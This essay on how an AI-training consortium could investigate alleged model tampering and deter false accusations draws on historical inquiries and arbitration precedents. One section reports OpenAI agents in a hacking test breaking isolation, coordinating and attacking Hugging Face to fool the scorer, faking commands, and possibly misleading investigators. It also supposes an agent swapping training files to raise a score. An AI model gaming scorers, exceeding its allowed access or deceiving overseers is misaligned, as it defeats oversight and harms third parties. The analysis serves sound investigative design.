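In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. In ten to twelve minutes it sank one boat, killed two fishermen and wounded six. To keep the dispute from getting worse, France suggested an international commission of inquiry, and Britain and Russia agreed.

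The UK Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904) sets out the rules for a commission of inquiry. Britain and Russia each supplied a senior naval officer and asked France and the United States to choose one each. These four were to pick a fifth, or the Emperor of Austria would choose if they couldn't agree, so neither side could stall the inquiry by rejecting every candidate. The commission set its own procedure and decided by majority. Its weak point was access to evidence, because the two governments promised help only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", and B could withhold its logs under a similar clause.

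The governments found the commission's mandate harder to settle than its membership. The Evening Post (1904), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a crisis of several days before they agreed that the commission could blame people of any nationality. This wording avoided presuming that the Russians were at fault. A consortium should settle such wording in its treaty. B will reasonably want the panel to be free to blame A's people, who supplied some of the data.

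The commissioners finished in three months. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905), the dispatch that sent their report to Washington, contains the full text. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that the Russian admiral was not justified in opening fire. The Russian commissioner disagreed, but all five accepted that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that the admiral had tried to stop his ships from firing on boats he recognised as trawlers. The commissioners wrote that they lacked the information to decide why the ships kept firing to port.

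The commissioners' expertise helped them infer that the fleet might have begun by firing at its own ship, since shells had also hit a Russian cruiser, the *Aurora*. As fellow officers, they may also have been kind to the admiral, because their report ends by declaring that nothing in it discredits his military qualities or his humanity. The Spectator (1905) admired the report, and the Cromwell Argus (1905), a New Zealand paper, called it a fair attempt to "split the difference". Russia accepted it and paid about $300,000, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. The polite ending probably made it easier for Russia to do so.

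A consortium could copy most of this. A and B would each name one of the five panel members, and the other three would come from a list of outsiders that all seven states had approved before any dispute arose. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could fill any seat left empty. The two nominees will usually vote against each other, which leaves the decision to the three outsiders. The nominees are still worth having, because B is more likely to believe the evidence is real if its own engineer has seen it.

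The admirals had lawyers only as advisers. Whether B is responsible is partly a legal question, so the consortium's panel should have a lawyer among its voting members, probably as chair.

### Experts who had to judge their own work

A later round of the beef hormones dispute shows how an expert's past can damage a case. After losing in 1998, the European Communities passed a new ban based on new scientific studies. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions anyway, and the Europeans complained. The panel asked for names of scientists who could advise it and received 71. Forty were available and 35 sent their details, but the parties objected to all but one of them.

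The panel chose six experts. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on the United Nations expert committee that judged the hormones safe. Boisseau had chaired its 1999 session, and Boobis had helped draft the report. The Europeans were disputing the committee's evaluations, but the panel thought the two men's experience made them more useful.

In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the panel had been unfair to the Europeans, and had compromised its own impartiality, by appointing two scientists to weigh criticism of evaluations they had helped to write. The test was whether the facts gave rise to "justifiable doubts" about an expert's independence, and the scientists' role in the evaluations did. The Appellate Body did not object to experts with strong views, which it said one should expect. It also dismissed a complaint that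 one of the two, Boobis, had received funding from drug companies, since nobody had shown a link to the hormones in dispute.

By this test, nobody who approved the specialist collection, wrote B's training code or wrote A's 400 questions should examine B's stage. Past work for an AI company would not by itself exclude someone. A former employee of the firm that supplied B's hardware is a harder case, because four of that firm's engineers are among the suspects.

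Candidates should also disclose facts and let others decide whether those facts amount to a conflict of interest. Boisseau had written only that, as a former civil servant, he had no conflict. The Appellate Body pointed out that this was for the panel to decide.

It also criticised the panel for sometimes siding with the majority of its experts. WTO members may base a health measure on respectable minority science, so the number of experts on each side did not settle whether the European measure was lawful. A consortium's panel must instead find out what happened, and it owes B's account no such deference. But counting experts is a poor method there too, because several may have relied on the same flawed test.

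### Pulp mills and whales

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had allowed a mill to pollute the river on their border. Scientists on both states' legal teams addressed the judges as advocates, so nobody could cross-examine them. The Court said they would have been more useful as witnesses. It then assessed the conflicting data itself and found that Argentina had not proved the pollution, but that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina of the project.

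Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in a joint dissent that the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it had in *Corfu Channel*. They also criticised the Court's practice of consulting "phantom experts", specialists whose advice to the judges the parties never see.

The Court did better in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia argued that Japan's whaling programme was not scientific research, and both sides called scientists who had to answer questions in open court. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always clearly explained how they calculated the number of whales they needed. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable given its stated aims, without settling what counts as science in general. They ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four.

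A panel could test B's explanation in the same way, by checking whether B's own daily checkpoints look the way they should if the model had forgotten what it learned. The panel need not settle how often models forget, which specialists may argue about for years.

The consortium's panel would include engineers, who could themselves become phantom experts. If a panel member privately concludes that a faulty memory chip explains the fall in the score, A has no chance to reply. The panel should put any such theory to both sides before relying on it, and anyone who runs a test for the panel should have to answer both sides' questions.

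### Laboratories that take examinations

The OPCW relies less on finding neutral people because it tests the laboratories that work for it. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory in any member state can apply to analyse samples, but must hold accreditation and keep passing proficiency tests. Under the criteria in OPCW (2026), it must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be at least two A's and a B. A laboratory that fails can lose its designation, after which it receives no more real samples.

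The tests are hard. Laboratories have 15 days to identify suspicious compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Support for Chemical Weapons Inspections*, an American laboratory that qualified in 2002 says other designated laboratories prepared its test samples, added chemicals to confuse the analysis, and graded the results.

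In real cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the inspected state may keep a portion to run its own checks. Each laboratory receives three unmarked containers with the real sample, a control and a blank, according to LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. If a laboratory reports a nerve agent in the blank, its work is faulty. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories took part, which makes it harder for governments to pressure them.

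This procedure suits AI models well because a checkpoint can be copied exactly, so every laboratory can examine an identical sample, which isn't quite possible with soil. The panel would send each of three laboratories B's checkpoint from the end of the eleventh day, along with several others made for comparison. It would leave them all unlabelled to make it hard for a laboratory to favour B.

The laboratories might identify B's checkpoint by its low score on A's grid, so the comparison models should also score low on it. The panel could repeat the eleventh day of training twice, once with a planted file that spoils the answers about the grid and once with honest data that omits everything about electricity grids, which would make the model likely to forget the subject. The laboratories would then have to distinguish sabotage from forgetting, which is what A and B disagree about. Each extra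 day of training would cost about €700,000, a thirtieth of the cost of B's stage.

If each of the three laboratories wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models, at least two will flag the same sound model only 0.7 percent of the time. If each catches 90 percent of altered models, at least two will catch 97 percent. These figures hold only if the laboratories work independently, with different methods and software.

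The consortium should also test candidate laboratories before any dispute arises. It could give each laboratory ten small models, an undisclosed number of them altered. A laboratory that guessed would classify all ten correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. Over several years, the results would also provide the false alarm rates a panel needs, which nobody has yet measured well.

If the assignments are secret, B cannot object to the laboratories chosen. Members could instead raise their objections when they approve the list, before anyone has made an accusation, and the panel could then draw three names from it in secret.

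### The shortage of independent experts

It may be impossible to find enough people who understand large-scale training and are independent of the major AI companies and the states involved. Suppose 300 people in the world are qualified. If 200 work for a major developer or did in the past two years, 100 remain. If the seven governments employ or fund 60 of these, 40 remain, and perhaps ten could leave their jobs at short notice. A and B could then reject three each, leaving four candidates for three seats. These numbers are invented, but the hormones panel had a similar problem. Only six of the available scientists had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one side objected to each of them.

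*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for the independent auditing of AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard terms would keep a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several organisations could also combine their staff when no single one has all the skills an audit needs.

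These measures help, but the field changes every few months, so a long waiting period can leave panel members with outdated knowledge. An engineer who left a leading laboratory three years ago may not know how it trains models now. It would be better to keep people with current jobs off the panel and let them give evidence to it, so that both sides can question them.

Blind testing is the best answer to the shortage because it makes neutrality less important. A laboratory with ties to B can still do reliable work if it doesn't know which model is B's, and its results on the planted examples will show whether it is competent. But blind testing can only help determine whether someone altered the model. Nobody can interview B's technicians blind, so the few neutral people available should be reserved for those interviews.

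### Three investigators at OpenAI

The closest thing so far to a forensic panel for AI was a joint investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had been taking a hacking test, ExploitGym, and should have been isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

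OpenAI gave the investigators access and set many of the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators spent six days on the premises. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of the work.

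The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, read a message board with 1.2 million entries, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents or search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. More than 7 percent of the transcripts also contained commands that the agents had faked. All the fakes the team found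 were small experiments, but they could have missed cleverer ones.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and supplying more data when they found gaps. Still, it is awkward for investigators to depend on the goodwill of the organisation they are investigating for access. In a consortium, the treaty should set the panel's questions and its right to records, so that B has no terms to negotiate. The panel should also have more than six days, because a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to METR's estimate in The Decoder.

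The investigators' best idea was to check whether OpenAI had given them everything. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The panel could do the same with B's logs. The joint laboratory has its own record of commands its staff sent to B's machines, and the panel could look for 100 of them in the logs. If B had removed 5 percent of the entries at random, the check would miss the gap less than 1 percent of the time. If B had deleted only the one entry that mattered, the check would probably miss it, so the members also need fingerprints of the logs.

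The incident also gives the panel reason to consider AI agents as suspects. If B's centre lets agents manage its training jobs, one might have swapped the file to improve some score, without any person intending it. The treaty should make the host responsible for what its agents do, and the panel should ask for the agents' transcripts as well as the staff's emails.

### How much assurance an inquiry can give

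Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, they see more private information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best current practice, the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, and the top two as not yet feasible.

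This is discouraging for A. To allege tampering is to allege that someone deceived the other members, possibly with the host's help, and only a fourth-level audit could rule that out using the host's records alone. But a consortium doesn't depend on B alone, since others can repeat the training. The panel may therefore be nearly certain about the model but know much less about the people at B's centre, so it should state its level of assurance separately for each answer.

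### Managed access to weights and logs

B will not give five outsiders free access to a centre that also works for its defence ministry. The usual compromise is managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the charge. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the charge. A consortium can adopt the same duty, but it cannot copy the list of permitted measures, because the panel would have almost nothing to inspect if B could log off its computers.

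| Material | Who sees it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Three laboratories | Agreed tests on sealed copies |
| Raw logs | Two examiners and both nominees | On site, with unrelated defence entries hidden |
| Staff | The full panel | Interviews, with a lawyer for the employee |
| A's test questions | The panel and B's nominee | On site, with no copies |

The main risk to the weights is theft. The whole 400-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive, and each laboratory that receives an ordinary copy is another place to steal it from. Instead of sending copies to laboratories, the panel can put an encrypted copy on a machine at a neutral site. A, B and the panel agree on a test program and record its fingerprint. A security feature in the processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and signs a statement of which program it ran. Only the scores leave the machine. These measures let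 B verify that nobody copied the model and A verify that nobody changed the test.

Secure hardware has flaws, and someone with physical control of a machine has the best chance of exploiting them, so the hardware should not be kept in B's centre. A fixed test also can't investigate an unexpected result. If the scores suggest something odd in one group of weights, an examiner has to be able to inspect those weights directly, so a few people need full access on site.

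The logs raise a different problem, because A will suspect B of hiding more than the defence work. A trusted engineer could replace each defence entry with its digital fingerprint. Since the entries form a chain, the panel could confirm that none was missing and count the hidden ones. If 40 entries were hidden on most days and 900 on the eleventh, the panel would ask the engineer to explain.

A also has secrets. The wrong answers about its grid may show an attacker which mistakes would cause a blackout, so the panel should not publish them. Publishing the panel's methods lets outsiders check its work but also teaches future saboteurs what to avoid. The panel could publish how its tests work and what they found, but withhold the exact questions.

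B's security officer will want to read the report before it is published. He should be allowed to remove secrets from it, but not conclusions. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The panel should include a similar statement, and if a deletion did matter, say which answer it affected.

### The form of the report

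The panel should answer three questions separately: whether someone altered the model, who did it, and whether a state is responsible. It should give its confidence in each answer and allow members to dissent on one while agreeing on the others, as the Russian admiral did. It must also be free to answer "unresolved".

In the running case, two of the three laboratories identify B's checkpoint as altered, and the third is unsure. Retraining the eleventh day with B's recorded files reproduces the drop in the score, while the approved files keep it near 87 percent. The replacement file is complete, plausible and wrong only about A's grid. The log shows that someone loaded it at 2:40 a.m. from a computer inside B's centre, using a technician's account. But the door records show that the technician had gone home at six, and three people, including one who worked for the hardware company, knew that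 his password was on a note under his keyboard.

All five panel members are about 98 percent confident that someone tampered with the model. They disagree about how likely it is that an employee of B's centre did it, assuming someone did. A's nominee says 75 percent, B's says 45, and the three outsiders say 55, 60 and 65. The average is 60 percent with or without the two nominees, which suggests that including them did little harm.

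| Question | Answer | Confidence | Dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did someone tamper with the model? | Yes | 98 percent | None |
| Was it an employee of B's centre? | Unresolved | 59 percent | B's nominee thinks it more likely an outsider |
| Is B responsible? | Unresolved | 59 percent | As above |

Here the panel answers "yes" at 90 percent or above, "no" at 10 percent or below, and "unresolved" in between. The answer to the third question follows from the answer to the second if the treaty makes each member responsible for its own centre. The panel has found no evidence either way on whether B's government ordered the change. It should not give a figure, because any number would be a guess that newspapers would quote as a finding.

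The members also need a separate answer on whether B guarded the model properly, since that decides who pays for the repeated stage. The note under the keyboard counts against B on this question.

The panel should deliver its first answer as soon as it has one, perhaps within two weeks, so that the members can repeat the stage. Both sides should then see a draft of the rest and have a week to correct factual errors. The final version should list the evidence that might still settle the open questions, such as the centre's camera recordings from that night.

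Allowing "unresolved" as an answer has two drawbacks. A timid panel could use it to avoid offending anyone, though it would still have to publish its figures and reasons. B, which may be innocent, could also remain under suspicion for years. The treaty could provide that an unresolved charge lapses after two years unless new evidence appears, and that until then no member may use it as a reason to stop B from hosting a stage.

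## Penalties and costs that deter false accusations

The panel has left the charge against B unresolved. B's staff have spent weeks in interviews and its customers have read about the alleged sabotage, so B asks the other members to penalize A. A hardly deserves a penalty, since all five panel members are almost sure that someone tampered with the model. But a state with no honest suspicion could have started the same procedure, and B is right that the treaty should make such accusations unprofitable.

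An accusation is abusive if the accuser knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. A sincere accusation that turns out to be wrong is not abusive, even if the mistake is expensive.

### What a liar can gain

A false accusation can delay use of the joint model. If A is building its own model, every month of delay is worth money to it.

An inquiry can also show the accuser things it would not otherwise see. *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accusing state propose an observer to accompany the inspectors. The inspected state can refuse, but as a rule it should accept, and the final report records any refusal. According to FAS's commentary on the test-ban treaty, some negotiators feared that states would use inspections to gather information. The treaty therefore requires inspectors to seek only the data necessary for the inspection's purpose.

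A member can also use an accusation as an excuse to leave the consortium. The test-ban treaty text published by the CTBTO, the body preparing to run the treaty, allows a member to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the member must say what the events were. Under a similar clause, A could allege sabotage, leave with a copy of the weights, and claim that B had broken the agreement first.

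Suppose the delay and the secrets are each worth €12 million to A, and the excuse is worth €6 million. A false accusation that secures all three then earns A €30 million, even if nobody finds B guilty.

### What existing rules say about abuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to refrain from unfounded requests for challenge inspections. After every such inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, the Council "shall examine" whether the accuser should bear any of the cost, but it need not charge anything, and the relevant article sets no scale of charges. The Council also has little evidence for judging abuse, because the inspectors report on the site and on how well the inspected state cooperated, not on what the accuser knew when it made the request.

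The test-ban treaty is more specific. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to respond. It can make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. FAS notes that the Council can do this without asking the conference of all members.

The list of penalties has gaps. The accuser pays only for the organisation's preparations, so an innocent state gets no compensation, and losing the right to sit on the Council may matter little to a state that has no seat. The list also does not apply when an inspection runs its full course and finds nothing. The Council must still consider whether the accuser abused its right, but it has to rely on the treaty's general enforcement powers. These allow the conference to suspend a member's rights if the member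 has ignored a request to correct a problem, a condition that is difficult to apply to a lie the member has already told.

Under WTO rules, a member should consider whether a complaint would be fruitful before bringing it, and both sides should use the dispute procedure in good faith. The Appellate Body described the first duty as largely self-regulating. The rules provide no penalty for bad faith, and a losing complainant does not pay a fine or the other side's legal costs.

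The weakest rule applies to cyberattacks, which resemble tampering most closely. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments agreed that accusations that a state committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". Their report is not binding and does not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who must see it. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General said that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind such an accusation.

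No state appears to have been penalised under any of these rules. The test-ban treaty is not in force, and no state seems to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW has had no abuse to review. When the Convention was new, some people expected three or four requests a year, according to Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Successive review conferences have asked the OPCW to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

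States have made accusations outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection process. At the 2003 review conference, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of breaching the Convention. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, mentions a Cuban charge against the American base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these accusers requested an inspection, so none risked a review of whether it had abused the right to request one.

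If penalties apply only to formal inspection requests, a state risks less by making its accusation in a speech. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer who contributed a chapter to Thakur and Haru's edited volume, thinks the Chemical Weapons Convention's cost rule might itself influence whether states make requests. A consortium's penalties should cover public accusations as well. If one member's minister alleges tampering on television, that member could have 14 days to file the accusation with its evidence or withdraw it.

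### Germ warfare in Korea

In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects that carried plague, cholera and other diseases. The United States denied it and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea did not accept the Red Cross as neutral, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for an investigation.

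People had reason to take the charge seriously. The United States had its own biological weapons programme and had protected Japanese scientists from prosecution in exchange for the results of their wartime experiments on prisoners. About three dozen captured American airmen confessed to taking part in germ attacks. A commission of scientists that included the distinguished British biochemist Joseph Needham visited both countries and concluded in September 1952 that the attacks had happened.

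The evidence against the charge is stronger. The commission relied largely on material and witnesses that its hosts supplied. After their release, the airmen withdrew their confessions and said their captors had forced them to confess. Defenders of the charge reply that the airmen's own government was then putting pressure on them. In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published extracts from Soviet documents, including a 1953 message in which Moscow told Beijing that the accusations "were fictitious". According to other extracts, North Koreans and Soviet advisers had faked infected areas.

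The extracts were copied by hand, and Russia has not released the originals. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, two Canadian historians, defended the charge in *The United States and Biological Warfare* (1998). But Wu Zhili, who ran the medical service of the Chinese forces in Korea, also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published after his death. Overall, deliberate fabrication is the much more likely explanation, at least for the later evidence.

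Wu's account also suggests that the first reports from the front may have been sincere, since soldiers found insects on the snow in winter and feared a biological attack. If so, the charge became abusive when officials kept making it despite their doubts and others fabricated evidence. A rule against abuse should therefore cover a state that makes a charge in good faith but repeats it after learning that it is false.

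### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, in West Berlin, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using fungal toxins in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing yellow clouds, followed by sickness and death. The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American university laboratory had found the toxins.

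Other scientists soon had doubts. The yellow spots on leaves and rocks were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the makers of the weapon had mixed the pollen in, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in large swarms. In 1984 they stood under a shower of these droppings in Thailand. British government scientists found no toxins in the samples they tested, and an American government team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 could not confirm the refugees' reports.

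The American government has never withdrawn the charge. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain?* (2007) that the refugees' accounts, medical records and other evidence together still point to a chemical or toxin attack. Something harmful may have fallen on the Hmong that had nothing to do with the yellow spots. But the bee explanation fits the physical evidence much better than a Soviet weapon does.

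Haig probably believed what he said, but he was wrong to make so grave a charge based on one plant sample and one laboratory when a few weeks' delay would have let a second laboratory test it. It is debatable whether that amounts to not caring if the charge was true. His successors had less excuse, since they maintained the charge after their own team had failed to support it.

Neither set of accusers received a formal penalty. Fining every unproved charge would have treated them alike, although one side probably faked evidence and the other probably misread it. A rule against bad faith would have distinguished them, but perhaps far too late, because the Soviet documents appeared 46 years after the charge. In 1952, the world could already see that the accusers would not let a neutral body check their evidence.

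### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose A keeps its €30 million gain even if the panel later finds that it lied, and the panel exposes 30 percent of liars. A penalty F costs a liar 0.3 × F on average, so lying stops paying when

0.3 × F > 30, or F > 100.

The penalty must exceed €100 million. Honest accusers also risk paying it, because the panel will occasionally mistake an error for a lie. If the panel misjudges 2 percent of honest accusers, each honest accuser faces an expected loss of about €2 million.

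The members could avoid judging anyone's honesty by fining every accuser whose charge fails. If a false charge fails 98 percent of the time, the fine needs to exceed only €30 million ÷ 0.98, or about €31 million. But an honest accuser with a 15 percent chance of success would expect to lose 0.85 × €31 million, or about €26 million.

| | Fine for bad faith | Fine for every failed charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
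| Chance that a liar pays | 30 percent | 98 percent |
| Fine that deters a liar | €100 million | €31 million |
| Chance that an honest accuser pays | 2 percent | 85 percent |
| Honest accuser's expected loss | €2 million | €26 million |

An expected loss of €26 million would deter useful complaints. At a 15 percent chance of tampering, a limited look saves the members about €45 million compared with certifying the stage unexamined, or about €6.4 million each if the seven share the savings equally. A might still complain because its own grid is at risk, but F or G would probably notice the same fault and say nothing.

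The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Let G be the liar's gain, d the chance that a liar pays and m the chance that an honest accuser pays. The smallest fine that deters a liar is G/d, and it costs an honest accuser

m × G/d.

The size of the fine matters less to an honest accuser than the ratio m/d, the chance that the rule fines an honest accuser divided by the chance that it fines a liar. This ratio is about 0.07 for the fine on bad faith and 0.87 for the fine on failure. If m is 2 percent for the fine on bad faith, honest accusers would prefer the fine on failure only if the panel exposed fewer than about 2.3 percent of liars.

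A failed accusation is weak evidence that the accuser lied, because most accusations fail anyway. Suppose 10 of every 100 accusations are lies, and that 2 percent of the lies and 15 percent of the honest accusations succeed. About 10 lies and 76 honest accusations would then fail, so fining every failed accusation would penalize nearly eight honest accusers for each liar.

Accusers ask for an investigation because the accused holds the evidence, which limits how well they can prepare a case. A fine on failure might still encourage them to prepare properly, and an accuser with a 90 percent chance of success has little to fear from it, since its expected loss is only €3 million. But the fine would also penalize sensible requests that fail. In a fictional exercise that Tucker describes, the United States requests an inspection based on an intercepted telephone call, infrared pictures of unusual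 night work, and a doctor who had met a factory worker but did not know his name. That request would be sensible even if the inspectors found nothing.

A correct accusation can also fail because the accused had time to remove the evidence. Syria learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would visit the Barzah research centre ten days later, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It postponed the visit, citing security, and the inspectors arrived on 25 February. Nobody has shown that Syria hid anything there during those weeks, but a report that found no violation after such a delay would be weak grounds for fining an accuser.

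Under the formula, reducing G also lowers the fine needed to deter a liar. If E continues tuning during the inquiry, the delay is worth nothing. If only outside examiners and sworn nominees see B's logs, and the nominees may not report their contents, the secrets are worth much less. A's gain might fall from €30 million to €6 million, the value of an excuse to leave. A €20 million fine would then deter a liar, and an honest accuser would expect to lose only €400,000.

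### What models of accusation add

The calculation assumes that A's choice affects only A and B. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Alexander Wolitzky and the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, suggests that false suspicion also changes what other states do. In their model, any of several states might attack a defender, who wants to retaliate against the attacker but has only imperfect evidence of which state it was. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too.

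A false charge against B could also protect a saboteur at C's centre, even if C had no part in the lie. Suppose the members find an alteration that must have come from B or C, and would normally suspect them equally. If A's lies make B seem three times as likely as C to be responsible, the suspicion on C falls from 50 percent to 25. This is a good reason to penalize liars even when B suffers little harm.

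The same model suggests caution about asking too much of accusers. Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but a defender can weaken it by requiring too much certainty before responding. A consortium would make that mistake if it discouraged every accusation that lacked proof.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model an authority that relies on an informant to learn whether someone is misbehaving, when the suspect can threaten to punish the informant. If the authority acts only on complaints, any investigation reveals that the informant complained. The threat can then silence the informant, and the authority may take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Their remedy is for the authority to respond less predictably, sometimes investigating without a complaint and sometimes not acting on one. The model allows for informants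 who have their own reasons to harm the suspect.

Fining every member whose allegation fails would discourage members from reporting suspected tampering. A suspect would not need to threaten its accuser, because the accuser would already risk a fine under the treaty. A lack of allegations might then mean only that members had stopped reporting.

The members can apply the remedy through random checks. Suppose one stage in twenty draws a confidential complaint, which always leads to a limited check, and the laboratory also checks 10 percent of the other stages at random. Out of 1,000 stages, 50 would be checked because of a complaint and 95 at random. Only about a third of checks would follow a complaint, so B could not be sure that one had prompted its own. The laboratory would still know who had complained, so it could pursue a liar.

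Neither paper models a penalty on accusers, so they support the case for a bad-faith rule only indirectly. Secrecy is also hard to keep among seven states. If the laboratory suddenly started testing questions about A's grid, B would guess that A had complained.

### Deposits, shared costs, quotas and reciprocal inspection

A fine deters only a state that will pay it, and a state looking for an excuse to leave the consortium may leave instead of paying. Other measures avoid this problem or reduce the need for a large fine. Their effects in the running case are as follows.

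| Measure | Effect on a liar | Cost to an honest accuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 million deposit, forfeited for bad faith | Makes the fine certain to be paid | About €1 million in interest over three months, plus €2 million in risk |
| Accuser pays half of a limited look | Weak, since €1 million is small beside €30 million | €1 million every time |
| One request per stage without new evidence | Stops repeated searches but not the first lie | Little, unless the evidence emerges slowly |
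| Accuser opens its own centre | Strong if it has secrets, none if it hosts nothing | Possibly large |

A cash deposit would favor rich members over poor ones. The consortium can get the same deterrent from the funds or machines that every member has already contributed. The treaty could freeze part of the accuser's stake during the inquiry and let the panel take a fine from it. A member that left while its accusation was under inquiry would have to wait for its share.

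Cost-sharing mainly deters trivial complaints. The test-ban treaty applies it on a small scale by making the accuser pay for its observer's stay. A modest charge is defensible because inquiries take resources from other work. In Tucker's exercise, an inspection of a large chemical complex needs 30 inspectors, and the OPCW cuts back its routine inspections to afford it. But if an honest accuser has to pay most of the cost, a poor member may put up with tampering that a rich one would report.

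Limits on repetition are the best protection against a member that wants to search a rival regularly. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not limit how many inspections a state can request or receive. The test-ban treaty's only limit is that a state need not accept two inspections at once. Requiring new evidence for each repeat request is better than a fixed annual quota, which would let a rival tamper freely once a member had used up its requests. For the same reason, a member that has lost its right to make requests should still be able to pass evidence to the laboratory, which can then decide whether to act.

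Reciprocal inspection would fail in the running case, even though it seems fair to make a state that wants to see a rival's logs show its own. A hosts no training stage and has almost nothing to disclose, while C, D and E would give up far more by complaining. The rule would therefore restrain the members that do most of the work and leave the others free to accuse them.

Fear of retaliation already discourages honest accusers. Asada lists it among the likely reasons the United States never requested an inspection of Iran. American law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, but the Convention does not, so a counter-request could lead the United States to breach it. Asada also mentions fear of revealing intelligence sources.

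Governments have tried to separate inspection from accusation. In 1989 Britain proposed that any state could ask for an inspection without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected this because they did not want more inspections of their industry. South Africa suggested a similar compromise in 2000, which also failed. India had a related worry about making challenge inspections routine and compared them to entering someone else's house. Asada proposes that two friendly states start by inspecting each other.

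These objections apply less to a consortium, whose members join to work on one another's machines. If every stage is routinely certified, a member that lies gains no publicity and no excuse to leave, and an honest member doesn't have to make a public accusation it might later regret.

### Proving that an accuser acted in bad faith

A bad-faith rule is useful only if a panel can tell when an accuser lied. To do so, the panel has to examine what A knew and did when it made the charge, separately from its inquiry into B's stage.

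- A ran the same tests in private, got results that cleared B, and left them out.
- A tested twenty subjects and reported only the one on which the model did badly.
- A or its agents altered the evidence.
- A publicised the charge but would not let the laboratory repeat its tests.
- A repeated the charge after its own experts had told it that it was wrong.

If A's government knew that the evidence had been altered, that alone is close to proof. A's refusal to allow a repeat is weaker evidence, since A may be protecting details of its grid, but it counts heavily if the panel has offered to keep those details confidential. A's motive counts for little, because a state that dislikes B and gains from its disgrace may still be right.

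The same rules should apply to A as to B. The side alleging bad faith has to prove it, and A has to produce its test records or face an adverse inference. Otherwise a host could answer every charge with a countercharge and avoid producing any evidence itself. The panel should hear allegations of bad faith only after it has reported on the model, so that B cannot use them to delay the main inquiry.

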